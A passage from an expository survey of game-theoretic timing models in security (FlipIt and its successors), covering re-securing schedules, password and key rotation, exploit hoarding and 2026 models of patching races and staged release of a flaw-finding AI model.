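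Driving it out takes a rate of 1/k1 and leaves the defender a benefit of 1 − k0/k1. To find the best rate for tolerating it, van Dijk and colleagues write z for α0·δ1, the average number of defender moves in one of the attacker's periods. The attacker's equation above then fixes the defender's rate at

α0 = (1 − (1 + z)·e^(−z)) / k1,

and the defender's benefit becomes a function of z alone. It peaks where

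k0/k1 = (e^z − 1 − z) / z³.

The eighth theorem states that this equation has a unique solution, but its proof gives two in the relevant range, and the smaller one is the peak. Comparing the two options shows that the defender should tolerate the attacker if the defender's move cost, k0, is at least 0.854·k1, and drive the attacker out if k0 is lower.

With equal move costs of 1 day, z is 0.62. The defender re-secures the system every 7.7 days on average, and the attacker breaks in every 4.8 days. The defender holds the system for only about a quarter of the time, and its benefit is 0.13 against the attacker's 0.54. As the attacker's move cost rises, the defender's best rate changes little until the cost reaches the threshold, where the rate jumps to more than five times its previous value.

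When the attacker's move cost k1 is 1.5 times the defender's cost k0, a defender using exponential intervals should drive the attacker out by re-securing every 1.5 days on average, for a benefit of 1/3. A periodic defender gets the same benefit by moving slightly more often than every 1.5 days. Under van Dijk and colleagues' theorem on exponential play, the defender should move fast enough to drive the attacker out whenever k1 is more than about 1.17 times k0. They call periodic play a poor choice against a last-move attacker unless the defender moves very fast, but above that ratio the exponential defender has to move just as fast. Exponential intervals therefore help only a defender whose moves cost nearly as much as the attacker's, or more.

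### Adding a minimum wait

Many exponential intervals are very short, so the defender often wastes a second move soon after the first, when it probably still has control. Van Dijk and colleagues' delayed exponential strategy avoids this by having the defender wait after each move for a fixed time Δ, and then for an additional exponentially distributed time with rate λ.

Van Dijk and colleagues' ninth theorem describes the attacker's best reply. If the attacker moves and finds that the defender moved less than Δ ago, it will keep control until the defender's fixed wait ends, so it moves again δ′ after that. If the fixed wait has already ended, it waits only δ′. The theorem does not give a value for δ′, and they had no formula for the benefits, so they ran a simulation.

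They programmed the game in whole-number time steps, ran each game for 100,000 steps and averaged the results of 10 games. The defender's move cost was 5 steps, except at the lowest cost ratio, where it was 10. They tried fixed waits of 0 to 50 steps and rates of 0.01 to 0.2, and for each combination they searched for the attacker's best δ′. The table compares their results with the theoretical benefits of the two simpler strategies.

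| k1/k0 | Periodic, fast enough to drive the attacker out | Exponential | Delayed exponential (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none possible | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The improvement at a ratio of 1.5 is large, from 0.33 to 0.63. The best parameters were a wait of 8 steps and a rate of 0.18, which give an average of 13.6 steps between moves. An exponential defender has to move every 7.5 steps on average to drive out the same attacker, so the delay nearly halves the number of moves the defender needs.

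However, this result depends on the size of the time step. From a random moment, the average time until the defender's next move is E[X²]/(2·E[X]), the same formula that explains why regular intervals beat irregular ones against a blind attacker. For these parameters, it gives about 7.9 steps in continuous time, while a move costs the attacker 7.5, so attacking would bring a small net gain. Whole-number steps can reduce the gain by about half a step, enough to turn it into a loss, and in the simulation the attacker stayed out. If the attacker kept playing, its benefit would be only about 0.01, but the defender's would fall below 0.4.

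A more cautious defender can keep most of the improvement. If it waits a fixed 7 steps and then moves at a rate of 0.2, the average interval is 12 steps and the average time until the next move is about 7.0. The attacker then cannot recover the cost of its moves however it times them, even in continuous time, and the defender's benefit is 1 − 5/12 = 0.58. The delay is clearly worthwhile, but a defender who sets it exactly at the attacker's break-even point could lose much of the benefit if its estimate of k1 is slightly wrong.

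Nobody has shown that the delayed exponential strategy is the best. Van Dijk and colleagues left open which distribution a blind defender should use against a last-move attacker. They also conjectured that a defender who reacts to feedback can always do better than a blind one.

### An attacker who plans one move ahead

The last-move attacker's best reply is easy to find for periodic and exponential defenders, but not for most other distributions. For those cases van Dijk and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb called Greedy. The attacker must know the distribution of the defender's intervals in advance. After each move it learns how long ago the defender moved, works out the probabilities for the defender's next move, and calculates for every possible waiting time z:

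L(z) = (expected control during the next z units of time − k1) / z.

It then waits for the z that makes L(z) largest. If L(z) is negative for every waiting time, it stops attacking.

Against an exponential defender, L(z) equals the attacker's long-run benefit from moving every z units, so Greedy finds the best strategy. It usually does so against a periodic defender too, but it can stop too early. If the first break-in falls less than k1 before the defender's next move, Greedy quits because the time left does not cover the cost of another move. It ignores that the break-in revealed the defender's schedule, which would let the attacker win a full interval with every later move.

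Van Dijk and colleagues constructed an example that shows the same short-sightedness more clearly. The defender waits 1000 units of time before its next move in 99 percent of cases and 1 unit in the other 1 percent. Every move costs either player 5 units. Suppose the attacker has just broken in, right after a defender's move. Under Greedy, the attacker does not move again after 1 unit, because 1 unit of control cannot cover a cost of 5, so it waits the full 1000.

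This is usually right. But one time in a hundred, the defender moves again after 1 unit and then almost always holds the resource until the attacker returns 999 units later. The defender's next move is then only 1 unit away, so Greedy's rule makes it stop playing for good.

An attacker who always came back after 1 unit to check would hold the resource almost all the time. The extra move is wasted in 99 percent of the intervals, which costs about 0.005 per unit of time, but it gains about 0.01 in control compared with a version of Greedy that keeps playing after a miss. Van Dijk and colleagues underestimated both figures because they counted the extra move in only 1 percent of the intervals, but they were still right that Greedy is not always the best reply.

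It also requires the attacker to know the defender's exact distribution. Oakley and Oprea found that a strategy that lacks this knowledge but learns during play mostly outperforms it.

### When the attacker sees every reset and needs time to break in

A last-move attacker has to make a move to find out what the defender has done, but a thief who reads someone's e-mail every day learns of a password reset from the first failed login. *Mitigation of Targeted and Non-Targeted Covert Attacks as a Timing Game* (Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags, 2013) analyses a game for this situation. The attacker learns of each of the defender's moves immediately and at no cost, but each attack takes an exponentially distributed time, with mean m, and fails if the defender moves before it is finished.

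The attacker's best reply to a periodic defender is simple. It either starts a new attack immediately after each of the defender's moves or never attacks, since any delay only shortens the time it can hope to hold the resource. If the defender moves every δ0 and the attacker attacks immediately, the attacker holds the resource in each interval for an average of

δ0 − m·(1 − e^(−δ0/m)).

As against a blind attacker, equal intervals are best, and the defender's best period is the solution of

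k0 = m − (m + δ0)·e^(−δ0/m).

The right-hand side rises from 0 towards m as δ0 grows, so the equation has a solution only if k0 is smaller than m. This leads to three cases:

- If k0 is at least m, the defender never moves, and the attacker breaks in once and keeps the resource forever.
- If k0 is smaller than m and the attacker's average control per interval covers k1, the defender moves every δ0 and the attacker starts a new attack after every move. This is the only equilibrium.
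- If k0 is smaller than m but the attacker's control does not cover k1, there is no equilibrium, for the same reason that driving out a blind attacker is not one.

Suppose a break-in takes 10 days on average and a move costs each player 1 day. The defender re-secures the system every 5.3 days, and the attacker holds it for an average of 1.2 of those days, or 22 percent of the time. The defender's benefit is 0.59. If break-ins were instant and move costs stayed the same, an exponential defender could get only 0.13 against a last-move attacker. Slowing break-ins therefore helps the defender even if each attack costs the attacker no more than before.

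Laszka and colleagues' result is compatible with the lesson of FlipIt that a defender should be unpredictable, although they concluded that the two contradict each other. The attackers in the two results need different information. A last-move attacker has to guess when the defender will move next, and it guesses badly when the intervals are random. An attacker who sees every reset doesn't have to guess and starts its attack at the same moment whether the schedule is regular or not, so irregular intervals only reduce the time the defender is in control.

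#### Opportunistic attackers

The same paper also models many non-targeted attackers, such as criminals who infect any computer they can reach to send spam. They each have so many potential victims that one defender's schedule does not affect their behaviour, so their successful attacks arrive at random at a constant average rate. The damage they cause adds to the targeted attacker's.

Non-targeted attackers, such as spammers, can create an equilibrium where none existed. A defender who faces only a targeted attacker has no reason to keep moving once that attacker has left. If there are also spammers, the defender has to keep re-securing the system. If it does so often enough to make a targeted attack unprofitable, the targeted attacker stays away and neither player wants to change strategy. A defender facing both threats is also less likely to give up, because each move repairs both kinds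 of damage.

When spammers and other non-targeted attackers are not threatening enough on their own, the defender can commit to a schedule. The sequel by Laszka and colleagues, *Mitigating Covert Compromises*, allows any distribution of attack times and lets the defender announce its period first. In one example, the average attack time and the attacker's move cost were both 1, and the non-targeted attackers did a tenth as much damage per unit of time as the targeted one. The defender gave up once its own move cost exceeded 1.09 if it made no announcement, but could profitably keep the targeted attacker out at costs of up to 1.93 if it did. Laszka and colleagues therefore advise defenders to publish their schedules.

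#### An attacker who notices late

Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2016), in *Stealthy Attacks with Insider Information*, considered an attacker between these two, who notices each reset after a random delay and whose break-ins succeed instantly. A periodic schedule is again a poor choice, because an attacker who has learned the times of two resets knows that the gap between them is a multiple of the period, and after learning a few more knows the period itself. Feng and colleagues therefore assumed that the intervals between resets are exponentially distributed.

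In one calculation, the attacker gives up as soon as the defender's average interval is shorter than k1 plus the average delay, which would make slow attackers easier to drive out. This seems to be a mistake. With exponential intervals, an attacker who notices a reset late has the same average time until the next reset as one who notices at once, so the threshold should remain k1. The delay does still help the defender, who keeps the resource until the attacker notices.

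### What this means for passwords, keys, virtual machines and audits

*Defending against the Unknown Enemy* (Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, 2012) uses the theory to advise organisations to make the defender's moves easy and the attacker's moves hard, for example by splitting keys among several servers. It also recommends monitoring systems closely and hiding the time of the last clean-up from intruders.

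Many organisations make their staff change passwords every 90 days. Bowers and colleagues treat a password thief as a last-move attacker, who would steal each new password as soon as it took effect, and advise resetting passwords at random intervals instead.

The paper's example is a company e-mail account. A reset costs $17, the average cost of a password call to the help desk of a large beverage company in 2004, and controlling the account is worth $2 a day to each side, so k0 is 8.5 days. The attacker's cost is based on the price of stolen e-mail passwords on underground markets in 2008, which ranged from $4 to $30. The table shows some of the results when the times between resets are exponentially distributed.

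| Price of a stolen password | Average time between resets | Attacker buys the password | Defender's benefit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 289 days | every 35 days | $0.06 |
| $10 | 116 days | every 38 days | $0.14 |
| $18 | 66 days | every 42 days | $0.27 |
| $20 | 10 days | never | $0.30 |
| $30 | 15 days | never | $0.87 |

The 90-day rule would cost the company about $0.19 a day and give it no control, so random resets are better at every price. At the low prices, however, random resets give little protection. If a stolen password costs $4, the owner controls the account only about 6 percent of the time.

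The recommended interval also drops from 66 days to 10 when the price rises from $18 to $20, so a company would have to know the market price almost exactly to choose the right interval. At $20 and above, random timing is unnecessary, because regular resets slightly more often than every 10 days would also drive the thief out. A thief who uses the account daily and needs some time to steal each new password is closer to the attacker in Laszka and colleagues' game, where regular resets are best.

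For the keys that control access to employees' files, Bowers and colleagues recommend regular replacement, often enough to make theft unprofitable. They assume that a company has 10,000 keys, that replacing one costs $1, and that an attack on all of them costs $10,000. Each stolen key earns the thief $4 a year, or $40,000 for the whole set, so an attack takes a quarter of a year to recover its cost (k1). Replacing the keys every 3 months is therefore enough to drive out a last-move attacker, and costs $4 per key per year. Every 6 months is enough if the attacker is blind.

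The company loses $200 a year for each stolen key, so the defence is cheap in comparison. The $200 figure comes from an estimate of what companies spend on each stolen credit card record.

If a cloud provider manages the keys, it may detect thefts more easily. Bowers and colleagues assume that each stolen key has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the thief and that a detected theft earns nothing. A thief who takes all 10,000 keys then has a 37 percent chance of escaping detection, which raises k1 to 0.68 years. The provider can replace the keys every 248 days, for $1.47 per key per year.

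All of these intervals assume that the thief earns $4 per key. If a thief could earn $40, the company would have to replace its keys about every 9 days, which would cost $40 per key per year. Any affordable schedule might fail to deter someone who wants particular documents for reasons other than money.

Staff can restore a virtual machine from its clean copy in a couple of minutes. Bowers and colleagues give no figures for what this saves, but the defender's gain can be calculated from the drop-out rate. If virtualisation cut the defender's move cost in the earlier example from 1 day to a tenth of a day, the defender's benefit from driving out a last-move attacker would rise from 0.33 to 0.93. This gain depends on the stored copy being clean and the intruder having no foothold elsewhere from which to return at no move cost.

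A customer who audits a cloud storage provider to check that it is keeping to its contract should make the audits unpredictable, since the provider sees each one arrive. Bowers and colleagues suggest disguising audits as ordinary requests so that the provider cannot tell when the last one took place, but they leave the design of such audits to future work. Unlike someone resetting a password, the customer learns from every audit whether the provider was cheating, and Bowers and colleagues advise using this to decide when to audit next. They do not calculate a schedule, and the theorems on last-move attackers do not provide one, because they all assume a defender who ignores such feedback.

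## How does the game represent a zero-day exploit that no patch can stop?

In the basic game, breaking in with a zero-day exploit is an ordinary move that costs the attacker k1 and always succeeds. The defender can evict the intruder by reinstalling the machine, but the new copy of the software has the same flaw, so the attacker can break in again at any time for another k1. No move in FlipIt fixes the flaw, so the game suits the period before a patch exists but can't represent the release of one.

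### An exploit as a price

A defender can drive out a blind attacker by re-securing the system slightly more often than once every 2·k1, where k1 is the time in control that the attacker needs to make up for one use of an exploit. If k1 is 10 days, re-securing slightly more often than every 20 days is enough. If k1 falls to 2 days, the interval shrinks to just under 4 days.

A defender whose own moves cost 1 day can still deter the attacker with the faster schedule, although its benefit falls from 0.95 to 0.75. If its moves cost 4 days, the benefit from deterrence falls from 0.80 to zero. Its best option is then to commit to re-securing every 64 days and tolerate the attacker, for a benefit of 0.06. If a defender doesn't notice that the attacker's move cost has fallen and keeps the 20-day schedule, the attacker's best reply is to break in about every 9 days, which leaves the defender in control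 only 22 percent of the time.

The attacker's cost k1 should include only the expense of each use of the exploit, such as writing a convincing e-mail and setting up servers. Finding or buying the exploit can be expensive, but the attacker pays for it only once, and a single payment of any size adds nothing to a long-run average over an endless game. Suppose an exploit costs the equivalent of 100 days of control to buy and 2 days per use. A defender who set k1 to 102 would re-secure the system every 204 days, but once the attacker owns the exploit, only an interval of 4 days or less keeps the attacker out.

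### Cheap and expensive moves

Van Dijk and colleagues suggest a refinement in which each player chooses between two moves. The attacker can use a published exploit or a zero-day exploit, and the defender can patch the machine or reinstall its software. Zero-day exploits and reinstallations cost more, but they always take control. A published exploit works only if the defender's most recent move was a patch, and a patch works only if the attacker's most recent move was a published exploit.

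A short game shows how the rule works:

| Day | Move | Opponent's most recent move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Defender reinstalls | None | Defender in control |
| 3 | Attacker tries a published exploit | Reinstallation | Attack fails |
| 5 | Attacker uses a zero-day exploit | Reinstallation | Attacker takes control |
| 8 | Defender patches | Zero-day exploit | Attacker stays in control |
| 12 | Defender reinstalls | Zero-day exploit | Defender takes control |
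| 14 | Defender patches | Zero-day exploit | Defender was already in control |
| 16 | Attacker tries a published exploit | Patch | Attacker takes control |

The moves up to day 12 make sense, but the result on day 16 is odd. The published exploit failed on day 3 against a freshly reinstalled machine, yet it succeeds against a machine that the defender has reinstalled and then patched, so the extra patch made the machine easier to break into. Similarly, if an intruder entered with a zero-day exploit and then also ran a published one, a patch could remove the intruder. Judging each player by its strongest move since it took control would fix both problems.

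More seriously, the rule ranks patching and reinstalling on a single scale, although they do different jobs. A patch closes a hole but may leave behind an intruder who has already come through it, while reinstalling removes the intruder but leaves the hole open if the new copy has the same flaw. Under the rule, one reinstallation also protects permanently against published exploits. In practice, a copy of a program becomes easier to attack as it ages, because people keep publishing new flaws in it.

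Van Dijk and colleagues propose this variant in a few sentences and do not solve it, but some consequences follow directly from the rule. If the defender only ever patches, the attacker needs just one zero-day exploit to keep the machine forever. If the defender only reinstalls, published exploits never work, so the attacker has to use zero-day exploits. If the defender only reinstalls and the attacker only uses zero-day exploits, neither gains by adding a patch or a published exploit, which would always fail. The equilibria of the basic game therefore remain equilibria here, with k0 as the cost of a reinstallation and k1 as the cost of a zero-day exploit. There may be other equilibria in which the players also use patches or published exploits.

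### Attacks that can fail

Johnson, Laszka and Grossklags (2015), in *Games of Timing for Security in Dynamic Environments*, criticise FlipIt and its successors for assuming that an attacker can move at any time, at the same cost, and always succeed. In reality, an attacker may have no exploit, or the one it has may fail.

The simplest correction is to let each attempt succeed with probability q, independently of earlier attempts. If the defender moves every δ0, a blind attacker's attempt wins at most q·δ0/2 on average. It stops paying when this is less than k1, so the drop-out rate becomes

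α0 = q/(2·k1).

An exploit that costs k1 per attempt and succeeds with probability q is therefore as easy to deter as a reliable one that costs k1/q. If each attempt costs 2 days of control and one in four succeeds, the defender can keep the attacker out by re-securing the system every 16 days. If every attempt succeeded, the defender would have to do so every 4 days.

This holds only if the attempts are independent. If an exploit failed because the target runs a version of the program without the flaw, it will fail again on the next attempt. The attacker then has to find another exploit, which takes time.

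### A defender who can make the attacker start again

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, built a version of FlipIt around that search time, called PLADD ("Probabilistic Learning Attacker, Dynamic Defender"). *Evaluating Moving Target Defense with PLADD* (Jones, Outkin and colleagues, 2015) studies defences that keep changing a system so that what an attacker has learned about it goes out of date. One widely used example shuffles where a program keeps its parts in memory, since many exploits depend on those locations.

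In PLADD, an attack takes a random amount of time. The first successful attack takes a long time on average, because the attacker does not know the system yet. Later ones are quicker, as they would be for someone who has already found a flaw and written an exploit for it. The defender has two moves:

- **A take** is the ordinary FlipIt move. It removes an intruder but has no effect on an attack in progress, and the attacker keeps what it has learned.
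- **A morph** also cancels any attack in progress and wipes out the attacker's knowledge, so that the next attack is slow again.

Reinstalling a program that has an unpatched flaw is a take, while replacing it with a different program that lacks the flaw would be a morph.

Jones and colleagues assume that the time an attack needs is exponentially distributed. They picture the attacker making repeated attempts, each with the same small chance of success, so the number of attempts up to the first success follows a geometric distribution. The exponential distribution is its continuous counterpart.

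#### Driving the attacker out with takes alone

If the defender uses only takes, at equal intervals of δ0, the game is close to the one by Laszka and colleagues in which a break-in takes time m on average and the attacker starts again as soon as it loses control. But here the attacker pays k1 to start an attack and c per unit of time to keep it going.

In each interval the attacker goes without control for an average of m·(1 − e^(−δ0/m)), as in that game, and pays the running cost c during that time. It succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−δ0/m), and after each success it must pay k1 to start again at the next take. Its gain per interval is therefore

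δ0 − (k1 + (1 + c)·m)·(1 − e^(−δ0/m)),

and the defender drives it out by choosing δ0 so that this is zero or less. (Jones and colleagues print one version of this condition with a plus sign in the last bracket, but their worked examples fit the minus sign.) If break-ins were instant, m would be 0 and the condition would become δ0 = k1, the threshold for a last-move attacker.

They also proved that such an interval exists for any distribution of attack times with a finite average. When the interval is very short, the attacker's gain is negative because it incurs the fixed cost k1 for almost no control. When the interval is very long, the gain is positive. The gain changes continuously in between, so it must be zero at some interval.

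If an attack is always at least as likely to succeed in any given hour as in a later one, the attacker should start a new attack as soon as it loses control. Otherwise, waiting can be better. Suppose the defender retakes the system at regular intervals and every attack takes exactly three quarters of an interval. An attacker who starts immediately after losing control gets in with a quarter of the interval left. If it instead waits slightly more than a quarter of the interval, its attack finishes just after the defender's next move, and it holds the system for almost all of the following interval. It then has control almost half of the time instead of a quarter, with half as many attacks.

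#### Takes or morphs

In two worked examples, a take costs the defender 1, a morph costs 3, starting an attack costs 1, and the running cost is 0.2. An attacker who knows the system needs 10 units of time on average to break in. The table shows the defender's benefit from driving the attacker out with each type of move.

| Average time of an attack after a morph | Only takes | Only morphs |
|---|---|---|
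| 100 | 0.82 (one every 5.5) | 0.93 (one every 42.7) |
| 20 | 0.82 (one every 5.5) | 0.74 (one every 11.5) |

Morphs are worthwhile if they make attacks take much longer. If they only double the time of an attack, the defender does better with takes, which cost less. Jones and colleagues tried many other values with exponential attack times and found none where mixing the two moves beat using only one. A small change in cost can therefore switch the best defence from never morphing to always morphing. The switch isn't always so abrupt. In one example with uniformly distributed attack times, the best plan had one take between every two morphs.

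Jones and colleagues chose deterrence as the defender's goal because they thought no serious system owner would accept the losses of a typical equilibrium. But deterrence requires commitment, as in the basic game. They note that practical advice would need parameters measured in real systems, whereas theirs are illustrative.

### When should an attacker spend a hoarded exploit?

In FlipIt, the attacker's exploit works just as well after each use. A real zero-day exploit may stop working after its first use, because if the victim notices the attack and reports it, the software's maker can write a patch. An attacker therefore has a reason to save a good exploit for an important occasion, but someone else may find the flaw in the meantime.

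Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled this choice for a state that holds a way into a rival's computers. In each period, the attacker sees how much is at stake now and knows only how likely different stakes are in the future. Two properties describe the exploit:

- **Stealth (S)** is the probability that it will still work in the next period if the attacker uses it now.
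- **Persistence (P)** is the probability that it will still work in the next period if the attacker does not use it.

The best plan is to use the exploit whenever the stakes reach some threshold. Write h for the probability that they do so in a given period, G for the average gain when they do, and w for the value today of a gain of 1 in the next period. The value V of owning the exploit then satisfies

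V = h·(G + w·S·V) + (1 − h)·w·P·V.

The first term covers the periods in which the attacker uses the exploit, and the second those in which it waits. Solving for V gives

V = h·G / (1 − w·P + h·w·(P − S)),

and the attacker chooses the threshold that makes V largest.

In their example, the stakes depend on the roll of a die, from 1 to 6, and w is 0.9.

| Persistence | Stealth | Best plan | Value of the exploit |
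|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | Use it at once, whatever the stakes | 3.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | Wait for a 3 or more | 4.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | Wait for a 3 or more | 5.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | Use it at once, whatever the stakes | 9.46 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | Wait for a 4 or more | 7.69 |

Stealth and persistence both make an exploit more valuable, but they affect its timing in opposite ways. An attacker has more reason to wait if the exploit is likely to last, and less if it can use the exploit again afterwards. It also has more reason to wait if rare but very important occasions may arise. If the six stakes were 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead, with a persistence of 0.8 and a stealth of 0.4, the attacker should wait for one of the three highest stakes rather than one of the four highest.

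Axelrod and Iliev applied the model to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. It relied on four zero-day exploits, and a patch for any of them might have disabled it, so its persistence was probably low. Its makers took great care to hide it, and it escaped detection for 17 months. The model predicts early use when persistence is low and stealth and stakes are high, and the worm apparently was used early. This is a weak test, because Axelrod and Iliev estimated the worm's properties after the event.

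They also considered what happens when more people search for flaws, for instance because buyers pay well for exploits. Others are then more likely to find any given flaw, so persistence falls and attackers use their exploits sooner. Exploit prices should also fall, because there are more exploits and each lasts less time.

In FlipIt, a day of control is always worth the same. When stakes are constant, the attacker's best strategy in Axelrod and Iliev's model, as in FlipIt, is to strike as soon as possible. Constant stakes are probably a good assumption for criminals who sell stolen card numbers, but not for a state preparing for a conflict. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders against judging their vulnerability by what they see in quiet times.

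#### Waiting for the defender to relax

An attacker may also hoard exploits because it expects the defence to weaken. Microsoft announced years in advance that it would stop supporting Windows XP in April 2014, and security professionals expected attackers to save their exploits until then. Johnson and colleagues asked when waiting would be worthwhile.

In their game, the attacker finds flaws in a product at a rate V(t), which can change over the product's life. Other people find and repair each flaw at a constant rate r, so a flaw the attacker has kept for time *a* still works with probability e^(−r·a). The defender chooses how much to spend on security at each moment, and an exploit does less damage the more the defender is spending when the attacker uses it.

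If the attacker never waits, the defender does best to spend in proportion to the square root of V(t). Never waiting is then an equilibrium exactly when

V(t + a) / V(t) ≥ e^(−2·r·a)

for every time t and every delay a. In other words, the attacker's discovery rate must not fall more than twice as fast as others repair the flaws. Suppose others repair about 5 percent of the remaining flaws each month. If the attacker's discoveries fall by 10 percent a month, the defender cuts its spending by about 5 percent, and an exploit does about 5 percent more damage a month later. This gain only just makes up for the risk of losing the flaw, so the attacker has no reason to wait. If discoveries fall faster, hoarding becomes attractive. If nobody else ever finds the flaws, even the slightest fall is enough.

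In equilibrium, however, an attacker who hoards exploits must randomise when it uses them. Johnson and colleagues proved this for the version of the game with separate time steps, provided that the attacker has some chance of finding a flaw in every period. If the attacker always waited for a fixed time, the defender would know that no attack could come in the first period and would spend nothing on security then, so the attacker would do better to strike immediately. The same argument then applies to the second period, and so on. Johnson and colleagues did not work out what an equilibrium with random timing looks like.

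### What changes when the defender can close the flaw

In all of FlipIt's standard results, the defender pays to regain control but never makes the next attack harder. If the defender can also make repairs, the defender's problem changes because the attacker's cost of finding an exploit recurs. Without repairs, that cost has no effect on the long-run average.

As a rough example, suppose that using an exploit costs a blind attacker k1 = 2 days of control and finding a new one costs 60. If defenders close each flaw after 120 days on average and the attacker replaces its exploit each time, its searches cost half a day of control per day. Against a defender who re-secures the system every δ0 days, the attacker's best benefit before subtracting search costs is 1 − √(2·k1/δ0). This drops to 1/2 when δ0 is 16, so re-securing every 16 days is enough to drive the attacker out. Without repairs, the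 defender would have to re-secure every 4 days. Spending on finding and fixing flaws can thus replace some of the spending on reinstalling machines, a trade-off that FlipIt cannot represent.

Three papers from 2026 model repair directly.

#### A race to find the flaw

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) is about AI assistants, which attackers can often mislead with just a cleverly worded document, but its game would fit other software equally well. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other responds, as in FlipIt with commitment.

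The defender first chooses how much to spend on finding flaws and on ending break-ins. The attacker sees this and decides how much effort *x* to put into searching for flaws. Both sides then race to find the same flaw, the defender at a rate D and the attacker at a rate s·x, where s measures how productive the attacker's effort is. If the defender finds it first, it closes the flaw and the attacker gets nothing. If the attacker finds it first, it controls the system until the defender ends the break-in, which takes 1/R on average.

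Control is worth v per unit of time to the attacker, and each unit of effort costs c, which it pays in advance. Its expected payoff is

(v/R) · s·x/(s·x + D) − c·x.

The first small amount of effort brings in v·s/(R·D) per unit, and further effort brings in less. The attacker therefore stays away if even the first unit doesn't cover its cost, which means if

D·R ≥ v·s/c.

The defender can deter the attacker by finding flaws quickly, ending break-ins quickly, or some combination of the two. If it finds flaws twice as fast, it can take twice as long to end a break-in. In FlipIt, by contrast, the drop-out rate sets a minimum speed for re-securing, which other measures can lower only by raising the attacker's cost.

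In Majumdar and Chavan's standard example, v is 4 and the other attack parameters are 1, so the product of the defender's discovery and repair rates must reach 4 to deter the attacker. If both rates are 1, the attacker wins the race half the time and holds the system for an average of 0.5 units of time per flaw. If the defender loses 8 per unit of time under attack, deterrence is best when raising the discovery rate by 1 costs at most 1, or when raising the repair rate by 1 costs at most 0.25. At higher prices, the defender should spend less and accept some break-ins. If both prices are high enough, it should add nothing to its existing defences.

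Faster repair can be worthwhile even if it prevents no break-ins. When Majumdar and Chavan reduced the attacker's cost to a quarter, the attacker broke in through 58 percent of flaws, whether the defender could invest only in discovery or also in faster repair. But the option of faster repair cut the average time the defender lost control from 0.58 to 0.25 units per flaw. When attacks cost little, the defender should therefore spend part of its budget on removing intruders.

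Majumdar and Chavan also asked whether a defender who keeps finding and repairing flaws will eventually run out of them. If there are N possible attacks, each open one has a chance of at least ε of being found in each round, and every repair works and lasts, then the probability that any attack is still open after t rounds is at most N·(1 − ε)^t. With 1,000 attacks and a 5 percent chance of finding each one per round, the defender can be at least 99 percent sure that all of them are closed after 231 rounds.

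If new kinds of attack keep appearing, as they do when software gains new features, the defender still blocks each one eventually, but there may always be another that works, and an attacker needs only one. The result also fails if later changes undo earlier repairs. Majumdar and Chavan note that further training can weaken an AI model's safeguards in this way.

#### Flaws waiting in a queue

A defender usually has many flaws to fix at once. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models them as customers in a queue. New flaws appear at a steady average rate, and the defender discovers each after a random delay, then patches them one at a time in order of discovery. While a flaw stays open, attackers who exploit it attract others, so the number of attackers can grow exponentially.

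The expected number of attacks per flaw is finite only if the attackers' growth rate is lower than both the rate at which the defender discovers flaws and its spare patching capacity, which is the rate at which it can patch minus the rate at which new flaws appear. If either is too low, a few flaws stay open long enough to attract enormous numbers of attackers, and the average becomes infinite. In a second version, where attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw, the average is always finite. The real average can't be infinite because the number of targets is limited, so the threshold is better read as a warning that damage rises steeply when either of the defender's rates falls behind the attackers' growth rate.

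In one example, the attackers' growth rate is 0.15, the discovery rate is 0.25 and the spare patching capacity is 0.20, and each flaw leads to 34 attacks on average. Cosandal and colleagues then suppose that AI doubles the rates at which new attackers arrive and at which the defender discovers and patches flaws, while new flaws appear no faster than before. Spare patching capacity rises to 1.20, but the attackers' growth rate rises to 0.55, above the new discovery rate of 0.50, so the average number of attacks becomes infinite. Equal improvements on both sides can therefore leave the defender worse off. If the discovery rate and spare patching capacity share a fixed budget, the defender does best to make them equal.

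#### Who gets the new tool first

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) adds a third player, the company that develops an AI model capable of finding flaws. The company can release the model to everyone at once, withhold it entirely, or give it to defenders some weeks before attackers can use it.

After the company's decision, a defender and an attacker work on the same flaws in weekly rounds. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, after which it can attack every week. The attacker can also wait for the patch and compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. Shipping a patch therefore protects the users who install it but exposes those who don't.

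Each step succeeds in a given week with a probability that depends on the AI model. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the company Anthropic, Landolt and colleagues put these probabilities between 0.26 and 0.37, and for its predecessor Claude Opus 4.6 between 0.14 and 0.29. Adding up the average waiting times for each step gives the time each side needs for a single flaw:

| | With Opus 4.6 | With Mythos Preview |
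|---|---|---|
| Attacker: find the flaw and write an exploit | 11.7 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Defender: find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch | 13.2 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

If both sides use the older model, the attacker finishes 1.5 weeks before the defender. If both get the new one, the attacker's lead grows to about 3 weeks. If only the defender gets it, the defender finishes 1.5 weeks before the attacker. The defender gains from having better tools than the attacker, because an equal improvement does little to offset the defender's longer list of tasks.

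The full game gives the same result. As the shared model improves from GPT-4o, a much weaker model from OpenAI, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's total losses hardly change. When there are two flaws and the model improves from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the company's best policy is to give defenders the new model 24 weeks early, which cuts the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, and Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the public release.

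The 24-week figure is much less certain than the benefit of releasing early to defenders. Landolt and colleagues obtained the success probabilities by asking five copies of another AI model, each in the role of a different security expert, to estimate them from test results. When they varied the probabilities within the range of the five copies' estimates, some period of early access was best in 80 to 95 percent of cases. But the best length depends on the cost of delay to the company, which they had to assume, and it fell to 12 weeks when there was only one flaw.

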